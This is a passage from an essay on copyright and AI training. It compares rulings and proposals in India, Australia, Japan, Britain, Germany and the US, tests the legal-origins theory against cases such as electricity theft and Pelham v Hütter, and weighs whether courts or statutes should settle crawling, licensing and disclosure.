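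Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, contrasts Bansal's ruling with the DPIIT committee's proposal. Bansal wrote that training would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. The committee's plan would replace all those licences with a single one, so his point does not count against the plan and could even support it. Bansal and the committee disagree about whether AI companies should pay at all. If Bansal's view prevails at trial, Parliament would have to charge companies for a use that the courts had found lawful. The US Congress did this to the makers of piano rolls, but those companies preferred a fixed price to the risk of a monopoly, whereas India's technology industry has opposed the royalty from the start.

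Bansal provisionally rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian copyright law could not apply to its training because its servers were in the United States. He said that storing the works there was only the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed them from India. OpenAI appealed against this part of the ruling on 21 November, and the court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Getty's training claim in London failed because the training took place abroad, but if Bansal is right, a company can't avoid Indian law by training in a more permissive country. The compulsory licence would also be stronger, since most of the companies that India wants to charge train their models elsewhere.

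### Australia changes direction

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that by September his government was considering allowing training on local content after all. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups wrote to Albanese about reports of a plan to protect AI companies from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licensing deals.

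The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) wrote in November that the government was also considering "extended collective licensing", which lets a collecting society license works even by people who have not joined it. No bill had appeared by then. EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026) reports that some of the options would let owners block training with digital protections, and that the government is weighing payments to creators against investment in data centres and AI training.

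In its letter, the News/Media Alliance calls the proposals a mining exception in all but name. This exaggerates, because a mining exception like Japan's pays owners nothing, but owners would lose control either way. A former head of Australia's competition regulator prefers licensing negotiations or court action and warns of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Such a challenge would probably rely on the rule that the federal parliament may take property only on just terms.

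### Speed, certainty and cost

| | Japan | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule on commercial training | In force since 2019 | None, after proposals in 2022 and 2024 | Proposed in 2025, not enacted by August 2026 |
| Training on open web pages without a licence | Generally lawful | Probably infringes, if the copying happens in the UK | Lawful, according to a provisional ruling |
| Who bears the cost of training on unlicensed works | Copyright owners | Owners, if companies train abroad | Owners now, AI companies under the proposed licence |

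Japan acted fastest, mainly because it legislated in 2018, before AI developers and copyright owners knew how much money was involved. Few newspapers or illustrators then had reason to fear data analysis. By the time Britain consulted in 2024, AI companies had spent billions on models, and copyright owners had seen what those models could do. But acting early also meant that Japan made its main decision before owners could know what they were giving up. Governments that wait will know more about the technology when they legislate, but they will also face much better organised opposition.

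Japan's statute gives developers a fairly reliable answer on training but gives newspapers much less certainty about retrieval. More than a year after the Yomiuri sued, the Tokyo court still has to decide how far the statute's exceptions reach. British law on training is clearer than the long argument about it suggests, but it does little for an owner whose work was copied in California. In Australia, a government promise has protected owners less than a statute would, since the government began to reconsider within about two months of Albanese's speech.

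Only India's proposal would make AI companies pay copyright owners who lack the money or evidence to sue. In return, all owners would lose the right to refuse the use of their work, including those who could have negotiated a better price. This would be a good exchange for most bloggers but probably a bad one for the news agency ANI, which asked OpenAI for $7.5 million.

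## Whether common-law or civil-law systems adapt better

Japan, a civil-law country, settled most questions about AI training by statute in 2018. Britain and India, both common-law countries, are still debating them. These examples fit poorly with a well-known theory in economics that common-law systems adapt better because their judges can change the law case by case without waiting for a legislature. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from banking and stock markets.

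### The case for judge-made law

In *Law and Finance*, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2002) compared up to 115 countries by whether their company law came from Britain, France, Germany or Scandinavia. Earlier research had found that countries with British law tended to have larger financial markets than those with French law, and they wanted to know why. One possible reason was political, in that civil codes had strengthened the state and left investors with less protection from it. Another was adaptability, because judges who can reinterpret an outdated rule help the law keep up with commerce.

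The study measured adaptability by whether court decisions count as a source of law, and by whether judges must rely on statutes or may also use general principles of fairness. It measured the political explanation by judges' independence from the state. When the study tested both explanations together, adaptability predicted financial development in 10 of 12 tests. Judges' independence never predicted it in the expected direction.

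The theory predicts that some civil-law countries adapt better than others. Comparative lawyers cited by Beck and colleagues argue that Germany's code left judges room to develop the law, while Napoleon's was meant to restrict them to applying it mechanically. French judges soon found ways around this, and built most of the law on accidental injury from a single article of the code. France's colonies received the official doctrine without the workarounds, so under the theory they should be the least adaptable.

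The estimated effect is suspiciously large. Recognising court decisions as a source of law is associated with extra private credit worth 130% of GDP, nearly the whole gap between the lowest and highest countries in the sample. Beck and colleagues name four countries at the top of that range, and three of them (the Netherlands, Japan and Switzerland) have civil law.

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) explain how judges might improve a rule even if they are biased. Their example is a dog that bites someone while off its leash. Suppose the dog's aggressiveness and how crowded the place is each get a score from 0 to 1, and the owner ought to be liable if the scores add up to at least 1. The first case involves only the dog's aggressiveness, so the judge can set a limit only for that, and makes owners liable if their dogs score above 0.5.

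A later judge hears a case about a gentle dog in a playground. She has to respect the precedent, but she can "distinguish" it by deciding that the new case differs in a way that matters. She might make owners of gentle dogs liable only where crowding exceeds 0.75, and owners of aggressive dogs liable wherever it exceeds 0.25. If cases are spread evenly across the scales of aggression and crowding, and the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the original precedent gives the wrong result in a quarter of cases and her revised rule in an eighth.

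A judge can also distinguish a precedent in bad faith. If the first judge made every owner liable, a later judge who favours dog owners could limit liability to the most crowded places, which would in practice abolish it. Gennaioli and Shleifer still found that the law improves on average, because opposite biases tend to cancel out while the new fact stays in the rule, though they don't expect the law to become fully efficient. In a related paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), they found that rules become unstable when courts replace precedents outright.

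The Third Circuit distinguished earlier software cases when it ruled against Ross, and a judge in a chatbot case could distinguish *Ross* in the same way.

### What happened to one rule in 461 decisions

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic study of law, argued in 1973 that common law tends towards efficient rules. Decades later he helped test the idea on real cases and found little support for it.

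*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) studies the "economic loss rule" in American construction disputes. Under this rule, if a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in rain, the owner can't sue for negligence to recover the cost of reinstalling them and has to rely on her contract. If the rain also ruins her furniture, she can sue for negligence.

Niblett and colleagues read all 461 state appeal court decisions they could find from 1970 to 2005. Courts made exceptions to the rule in 171 of them, and 57 of those decisions used an exception that courts elsewhere rejected. Exceptions became rarer for about 20 years and then more common again. The researchers remark that they would have concluded that the law had converged if they had written the paper ten years earlier.

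Courts in different states also adopted different rules. Colorado's courts let homeowners sue careless builders, while those in neighbouring Utah did not. New York's courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California's in 53%. Neither the judges' politics nor the way states appoint them explained such differences. Niblett and colleagues blame the lack of convergence mainly on courts distinguishing earlier cases, the same technique that improves the law in the dog-bite model.

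We can't judge how common law behaves in general from one rule, especially one on the disputed boundary between contract and negligence. State courts also don't have to follow each other, and the US Supreme Court can't correct them on state law, but it can impose a single answer on fair use, which is federal law. However, construction hardly changed in those 35 years, whereas AI changes every few months, so judges will have far more new facts on which to distinguish earlier cases.

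### Doubts about sorting countries by origin

Critics of this research doubt that legal origin is the real cause. British colonies inherited other institutions along with British law, and countries with French law are mostly Catholic. Beck and colleagues reply that the link between legal origin and finance remains after they account for religion and several other differences.

A harder problem for the theory is that in 1913 France's stock market was about twice as large as the American one relative to the size of the economy, as Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales (2003) found in *The Great Reversals*. France already had Napoleon's code then, so the code alone can't explain why France later fell behind. Also, when Holger Spamann (2010) corrected a widely used index of shareholder rights in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited*, common-law countries no longer scored higher.

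Judges in common-law countries can also be slow to adapt. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that English law kept the rule that only a party to a contract can sue on it, while continental legislatures gave rights to others a contract was meant to benefit.

### Can anyone steal electricity?

Early electricity customers soon learned to bypass their meters. Theft generally meant taking a thing, and lawyers disagreed about whether electricity was one.

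The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, decided on 20 October 1896 that taking electricity was not theft. According to La Houille Blanche's *L'Électricité et la Police correctionnelle* (1905), the judges held that people could steal only physical objects, and scientists by then regarded electricity as a form of energy, not a fluid running along a wire. The court ruled the same way again. Brodowski (2010), in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*, notes that law students still learn these rulings as the classic example of the ban on analogy in criminal law, which forbids judges to punish people for conduct that merely resembles a crime in the code.

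Parliament then moved quickly, first debating a bill on 27 February 1900 and passing it on 23 March, according to the index in Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität*. The new law, the *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), made it a crime to take someone else's electricity through a conductor not intended for that purpose. This covered a wire around the meter but not the unauthorised use of an appliance already connected. By 1908 parliament was asking the government for a more effective law, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek.

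The narrow wording still causes odd disputes. In 2009 a German employee temporarily lost his job for charging his phone at work with about €0.00014 worth of electricity. Brodowski discusses whether this was also a crime. One common view is that someone who uses another person's kettle without permission commits the offence only if they have to plug it in first.

French judges treated taking electricity as theft without waiting for a new statute. In March 1904 an electrician found two wires bypassing the meter of a customer named Viller, and the appeal court in Nancy upheld Viller's conviction for theft. The court declined to decide whether electricity was a fluid or a form of energy. It reasoned that electricity could be private property either way, because people accumulate it, direct it and use it.

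According to Académie de Versailles' *L'électricité est-elle susceptible de vol ?*, France's highest court ruled in 1912 that electricity could be stolen because it visibly passes from one person's possession to another's. The criminal lawyer Émile Garçon had objected that if judges recognized the theft of something immaterial, no one could tell how far the offence would extend. He wanted them to acquit so that the legislature would have to act. The legislature eventually included the theft of energy in the criminal code that took effect in 1994.

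In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court convicted a man who had stopped his electricity meter, holding that electricity was a "good" because people can control it. In 2012 the same court held that players could steal virtual objects in the online game RuneScape. TechnoLlama's *All your loot are belong to us* connects this decision to the electricity case. But in 1996 the court had refused to treat computer data as a good, because the owner doesn't necessarily lose data when someone else obtains them. The owner of a web page still has it after a crawler copies it, so scraping would not be theft even under the court's broad reading of "good".

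England, the home of the common law, dealt with electricity by statute. La Houille Blanche mentions an act of 1882, and a later act of 1916 made taking electricity punishable like simple larceny (Irish Statute Book, *Abstracting of electricity*). In the Philippines, which had a Spanish penal code under American rule, judges convicted a man of larceny for bypassing his electricity meter (Philippine Supreme Court, *The United States v. Ignacio Carlos*, 1911).

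These results are nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the adaptability theory. German judges, who are considered flexible under the theory, refused to extend the old word, while Dutch judges, whose law descends from Napoleon's, extended it repeatedly. Wording doesn't fully explain the difference either. An East German court, in a ruling published in Neue Justiz (1971), held that electricity was a *Sache*, the same word for "thing" that the Reichsgericht had refused to apply to electricity. The East German court reasoned that the code protected socialist property in every form.

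Criminal cases are a limited guide to copyright, because judges have good reason to read statutes more strictly when someone may go to prison. In the 1955 civil dispute over Grundig's tape recorders, German judges went well beyond the wording of the statute.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

A closed list of copyright exceptions can bind judges who want to be flexible. In 1997 the German music producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas took about two seconds of drumming from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the band Kraftwerk, and repeated it throughout a rap song. Two members of the band sued.

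German copyright law then had a fairly open clause, section 24, which let people freely use an existing work to create an independent new one. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court sided with the producers and told the lower courts to give more weight to artistic freedom. But EU law also governs copyright exceptions, so the case went to the EU's highest court.

In *Pelham v Hütter* (2019), that court held that even a very short sample infringes a record producer's rights if listeners can still recognise it. It also held that Germany could not keep section 24, because it went beyond the exceptions listed in the EU's 2001 copyright directive. In two press cases decided the same day, the court ruled that national judges may not add exceptions to protect free expression, because in its view the directive's list already balances that freedom against copyright.

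In 2021 Germany replaced section 24 with an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, which the directive allows. Two years later, German judges had to ask the EU court what "pastiche" means.

Under *Pelham*, judges in EU countries such as Germany and Hungary can't excuse an AI company's copying just because they think it is harmless, whereas an American judge can count the lack of harm in the company's favour. The German parliament can't fix this by passing its own fair use clause, because the court in *Pelham* rejected a national statute, section 24 of the German Copyright Act, for going beyond the EU's list of permitted exceptions. English judges were bound by the same list until Brexit, and their common-law tradition gave them no way around it.

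Judges still have a good deal of freedom in interpreting the listed exceptions. Advocate General Szpunar thought AI training generally fits the 2019 exception for text and data mining, while the Munich judges held that it does not cover memorised song lyrics.

### The record on AI

| Country | Legal family | Main text on copying for AI training | How open it is | First substantive ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
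| United States | Common law | Fair use, section 107 | Open: judges weigh four factors | 2025 (Ross) |
| United Kingdom | Common law | Copyright act of 1988 | Closed list; mining only for non-commercial research | 2025 (Getty), but not on training |
| India | Common law | Fair dealing | Closed list of purposes, which one judge read broadly | 2026 (ANI), provisional |
| Germany | Civil law | National act based on EU directives | Closed list with a broad mining exception | 2024 (LAION), on a data set |
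| Japan | Civil law | Article 30-4 | Broad permission with an open-ended limit on harm | None yet |

A German court ruled first, which suggests that common-law courts don't adapt faster, though being first also depends on who sues. GEMA also got its ruling against OpenAI about a year after suing, while *The New York Times* has waited nearly three years for a decision on fair use. Much of this difference comes from procedure. American parties can spend years demanding documents from each other before a judge rules, and German courts have no comparable stage.

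Whether a country has a common-law or civil-law system doesn't predict the content of its rules either. American fair use, the most flexible text in the table, is a statute, while Britain shares the common-law tradition but has a closed list of exceptions. Japan's civil code is modelled largely on Germany's, yet Japan permits commercial training more broadly than Germany, where copyright owners can opt out.

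The wording of the statute explains these differences better than legal tradition does. A statute can be open because it leaves the decision to judges, as in the United States, or because it permits a great deal, as in Japan. Under the American statute, Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about what counts as market harm. A company that wants to train on web pages may prefer even the EU's closed list of exceptions, which includes one for text and data mining, to fair use, provided the owners haven't opted out.

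A closed list of copyright exceptions is a bigger problem when a new use appears that legislators did not foresee. Retrieval is closer to this situation than training is. American judges can weigh how a chatbot's answer affects a newspaper, whereas European judges have to decide whether the answer fits rules about temporary copies and "very short extracts".

Outcomes also depend on the individual judge. Justice Bansal in Delhi broadened the meaning of "private", while Mrs Justice Smith in London refused to broaden "infringing copy", although both were common-law judges interpreting statutes with shared British origins.

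With only five countries to compare, nobody can separate the effect of statutory wording from the effects of individual judges and how recently the legislature acted. Wording is still a better guide than whether a country has a common-law or civil-law system, and a legislature can change it. South Korea, whose civil code draws heavily on Germany's, added an American-style fair use clause to its copyright act in 2011. Korean judges now weigh four factors very similar to those Judge Stein has to weigh in New York.

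## The arguments for courts and for statutes, tested on these cases

South Korean judges can weigh fair use because their legislature passed a statute allowing it. Courts and legislatures both shape the law in nearly every country, so the practical question is how much a legislature should decide in advance. American judges and scholars had the same debate about photocopiers, tape recorders and the early internet, and many of their points apply to crawlers.

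### The case for courts

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, thought internet law made no more sense as a subject than "the law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales or people kicked by horses, but lawyers learn to handle them by studying contracts and injuries in general. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he adds that lawyers usually predict technology wrongly, so they should hesitate to design law around it. The rapid growth of search and live fetching supports his view so far, since a statute limited to training would not have covered either.

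Not all of Easterbrook's argument helps AI companies, though. He called the fair use factors "fuzzball" and complained that researchers still couldn't tell which articles they were free to photocopy. He wanted clear, tradable rights and would generally give them to authors first, because an author who holds a right can still let everyone copy, while an author without it would need a contract with every copier. He also suggested a system much like pay-per-crawl, in which computer files would carry their own permissions and prices, and other programs would read these and pay automatically.

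Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that lawyers can learn a general lesson from the internet, that software can control people's behaviour much as law does. Bot detection, for example, keeps out crawlers that a site's terms of service would not.

The recent argument for relying on courts is mostly that it may be too early to legislate. Shira Perlmutter, whom the White House tried to dismiss as head of the Copyright Office in 2025, testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026. Donaldson (2026), in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, reports her view that legislation on training may be premature until fair use proves unable to cope. Perlmutter accepted that the rulings so far diverge, but thought that a new fair use section would be hard to draft and that licensing might reduce the uncertainty. A copyright scholar interviewed in Harvard Magazine's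 *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* dislikes most generative AI but also thinks fair use is generally handling it. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House also asks Congress to leave fair use to the courts.

Courts can also treat different kinds of work differently. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, made this point in a lecture in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). She thinks AI threatens the market for visual art more than the market for code that programmers gave away. And judges can correct mistakes. In the Ross case, Judge Bibas changed his mind about fair use, and the appeals court then corrected him on the amount taken.

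### The case for statutes

A court can't act until someone sues, and it usually hears only from people with the money or motive to take part. Samuelson gives the example of students who train their own small models on copyrighted works. Neither OpenAI nor the publishers suing it have any reason to ask for a separate rule for these students, yet a broad ruling against OpenAI could make the students' research illegal. A legislature can protect them in advance, as the EU did with its exception for scientific research.

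Senator Thom Tillis objected to Perlmutter's advice to wait. He warned that copyright could go the way of patent law, where, in his view, the standard for what people can patent is now narrower than Congress intended. Perlmutter was more open to Congress filling a gap left by the Supreme Court's recent decision in Sony Music's case against the internet provider Cox. Sony had won $1 billion from Cox over its customers' piracy before the case reached the Court. Perlmutter told the hearing that the Court's decision left "a bit of a hole in the law" on when a company is liable for helping others infringe.

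Angela Luna of the American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that Congress will have to reconcile the judges' different approaches to market harm and piracy. Appeals courts may resolve some of these differences, but only in cases that reach them. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended a case that could have helped them do so. A judge in a private lawsuit also can't set a royalty for the whole industry or make every AI company publish its sources.

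### Who writes the statutes

In 1905 the Librarian of Congress began a series of meetings in New York to draft a new copyright law. He invited publishers, authors, libraries and printers' unions, but not the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or films. One phonograph representative found out and attended uninvited. The meetings produced a bill that would have made unlicensed piano rolls illegal, as Litman (1989) recounts in *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change*. The roll makers got their compulsory licence only after protesting loudly in Congress.

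Congress again relied on industry negotiations for the Copyright Act of 1976, which took 21 years. Litman writes that copyright owners received broad rights that would also cover future technology, while each industry in the talks got a narrow exception that suited its own business. Companies that came later faced the broad rights without an exception. She writes that members of Congress had stopped asking whether a bill was good and instead asked whether "current stakeholders" agreed on it.

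She does see advantages in this, because the negotiators know their industries and a bill that no powerful group opposes is much more likely to pass. Peter Menell, another Berkeley scholar, gave a more favorable account of the 1976 Act at a conference in April 2026. According to notes published as *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026), he pointed out that copyright owners didn't get everything. Cable operators did well, for instance, and record companies got no right to charge radio stations for playing their records. The note-taker comments that this is nearly Litman's own account, because the groups that did well were the ones that had taken part in the negotiations.

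The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act fits Litman's pattern. A publishers' association wrote it, and it has no exception for archives, researchers or reporters who use disguised crawlers.

### Statutes that nobody gets round to changing

In his 1982 book *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, argued that "getting a statute enacted is much easier than getting it revised" (quoted in MacIsaac, *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes*, 1983). As a result, judges have to apply laws that no longer make much sense. Calabresi wanted to let them update such a statute, or make the legislature reconsider it, if it no longer fitted the rest of the law and no longer had majority support.

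MacIsaac objected that many statutes, perhaps most, are vague enough for judges to update through interpretation. The German judges who ruled against Grundig in 1955 did roughly this when they narrowed an exception from 1901. Under *Pelham*, though, judges in the EU can't add to a list of exceptions, however outdated it is.

Calabresi's proposal would be especially hard to apply to AI training. A judge would have to guess whether a majority still supports fair use when the copier is an AI company, and Congress hasn't been able to agree on that.

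Statutes can also keep judges from developing rules of their own. Law & Liberty's *Does Common Law Survive the “Age of Statutes”?* counts 99 cases in which American courts used the phrase "stolen information". But most such disputes depend on a statute, so judges rarely have to decide whether information is property at common law.

### When a detailed rule is worth writing

People often talk as if statutes were precise and court-made law were vague, but fair use is a vague statute. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, offers a better distinction. With a rule, such as a speed limit, someone works out what the law requires before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, a judge works out most of it afterwards. A detailed rule costs more to write, while a standard costs more to apply. In a simple version of his comparison, the rule is cheaper overall if

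R + n × r < S + n × s

where:

- R is the cost of writing the rule, and S the cost of writing the standard;
- r is the cost of applying the rule once, and s the cost of applying the standard once, including legal advice and court time;
- n is the number of times people have to apply the law before it needs replacing.

If the standard costs more to apply than the rule (s > r), this is the same as n > (R − S) / (s − r), so writing a rule becomes more worthwhile as the same question comes up more often.

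Suppose, using invented figures, that a country wants crawlers to identify themselves. It could spend $20 million on hearings and technical work to write a detailed rule specifying the name, contact address and list of purposes that a crawler must send. Or it could spend $2 million on a statute that only tells crawlers to identify themselves "adequately". Checking a crawler against the detailed rule costs $100, while getting a lawyer's opinion on "adequately" costs $4,000. The detailed rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $3,900 per check, so it is cheaper overall if people have to make more than about 4,615 checks.

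| Checks before the law needs replacing | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $20.25 million | $12 million |
| 10,000 | $21 million | $42 million |

If people make 10,000 checks a year, the rule pays for itself in under six months. But if crawlers change so much that the rule is useless after three months, the country should have chosen the standard. Easterbrook's warning about technology is, in effect, that people may make few checks before a rule becomes outdated.

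This version leaves out the cost of mistakes, which matters a great deal for some questions. For example, anyone could apply a rule that a chatbot may not repeat more than 15 consecutive words of an article, at a cost of $100 per answer. But the rule would allow the close paraphrase of the item about the ticket seller at Badacsony and forbid a harmless quotation from a long report. If such mistakes cost $5,000 per answer on average, the rule's total cost is $5,100 per answer. A standard that costs $4,000 to apply, and whose mistakes cost $1,000 on average, comes to $5,000. The rule would then be more expensive than the standard, however many answers people check.

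### Four complaints

The first complaint, that courts are too slow, is true in the United States. Ross had been out of business for five years when the appeals court ruled against it, and *The New York Times* is still waiting for a decision on fair use. But legislatures have rarely been faster once a dispute was under way. British ministers have spent over four years considering AI training without changing the law, and a judge in Delhi ruled while India's compulsory licence was still a proposal in a working paper. Japan was quick only because it legislated before the dispute began. German courts have also been much faster than American ones. Slow American courts are therefore a weak reason to send the dispute to Congress.

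People who prefer courts complain that legislatures are stuck or captured by industry. Congress does get stuck. None of the four bills on crawling and training has passed, and Samuelson recalls that while the *Sony* case was pending, opponents of bills on home taping would walk out so that too few members remained to discuss them. But the EU, Germany and Japan have all legislated on copying technology. The evidence of capture is mixed. Publishers wrote the bot bill and industries negotiated the 1976 Act, but in Britain thousands of people answered a consultation and helped stop a plan that favoured AI companies.

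Narrow statutes do go out of date, as the two-cent royalty of 1909 did. When Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders in 1992, the computer industry got hard drives excluded, and Samuelson says technology then bypassed the law. General wording lasts better. Judges are applying the 1998 ban on breaking digital locks to Google's SearchGuard, and the EU's mining exception probably covers training even though its drafters weren't thinking of chatbots. Litman concluded that copyright needs flexible provisions and general principles. But Congress may not be good at writing them, since Nimmer (2004), in *Codifying Copyright Comprehensibly*, found a marked decline in the drafting of copyright amendments after 1992.

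Trial judges have provided very little certainty on fair use. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about market harm. Alsup and Thompson also treated similar contract claims differently. A supreme court can provide much more certainty. After *Sony*, manufacturers knew they could sell video recorders. A statute doesn't guarantee certainty. The Hamburg courts disagreed about what "machine-readable" requires, and Litman found in *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987) that courts applying the 1976 Act relied mainly on rulings about the statute it had replaced.

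### Dividing the work

Courts should judge whether a chatbot's answer is too similar to an article, because each pair of texts is different and a judge can read both. A fixed limit on copied words would give the wrong result in many cases. Szpunar's test is a standard for judges to apply case by case. It will produce some inconsistent rulings, but they will probably do less harm than a precise rule that companies can easily get around.

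A uniform rule suits bot identification because millions of requests raise the same question, and it matters more that everyone uses the same format than which format they use. Courts have little to work with, because trespass requires harm to a server and section 1201 requires something like a lock. A legislature should therefore require bots to identify themselves, but leave the technical details to a body that can update them. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act does not give the FTC that power. Calabresi gave one reason to be wary of agencies when he called them "a dismal disappointment" at keeping law up to date. Litman notes that a 1980s proposal for a federal copyright agency found no support, partly because people distrust government control over expression. But an agency that only specifies how a crawler gives its name would have little power over what anyone publishes.

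Prices are harder to assign. Publishers and AI companies can often bargain over each page used for retrieval, as Easterbrook hoped, provided the publisher can keep out crawlers that don't pay. Training involves too many owners to bargain with each one. A court can award damages for past copying, but Samuelson points out that any licence it ordered would cover only the people in the case. Only a legislature can create a licence for everyone, and it would need to let someone revise the rate, or it will become as outdated as the two-cent rate did.

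Samuelson doubts that Congress could pass such a licence, and she sees two problems even if it did. Sending 50 cents to each of a huge number of owners could cost more than it is worth. And companies that trained before the law changed would have got their training material for free, while newer competitors would have to pay. India's committee tried to avoid the second problem by charging for past training too.

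Requiring AI companies to disclose their sources is the clearest job for a legislature. A court can order a company to reveal what it copied, but only after someone has sued, often without knowing whether the company used their work. ANI and Like Company both sued over training with articles published after the models' cut-off dates. A public list of sources and dates could have shown them this before they sued, and might have given the judges a better case to decide.
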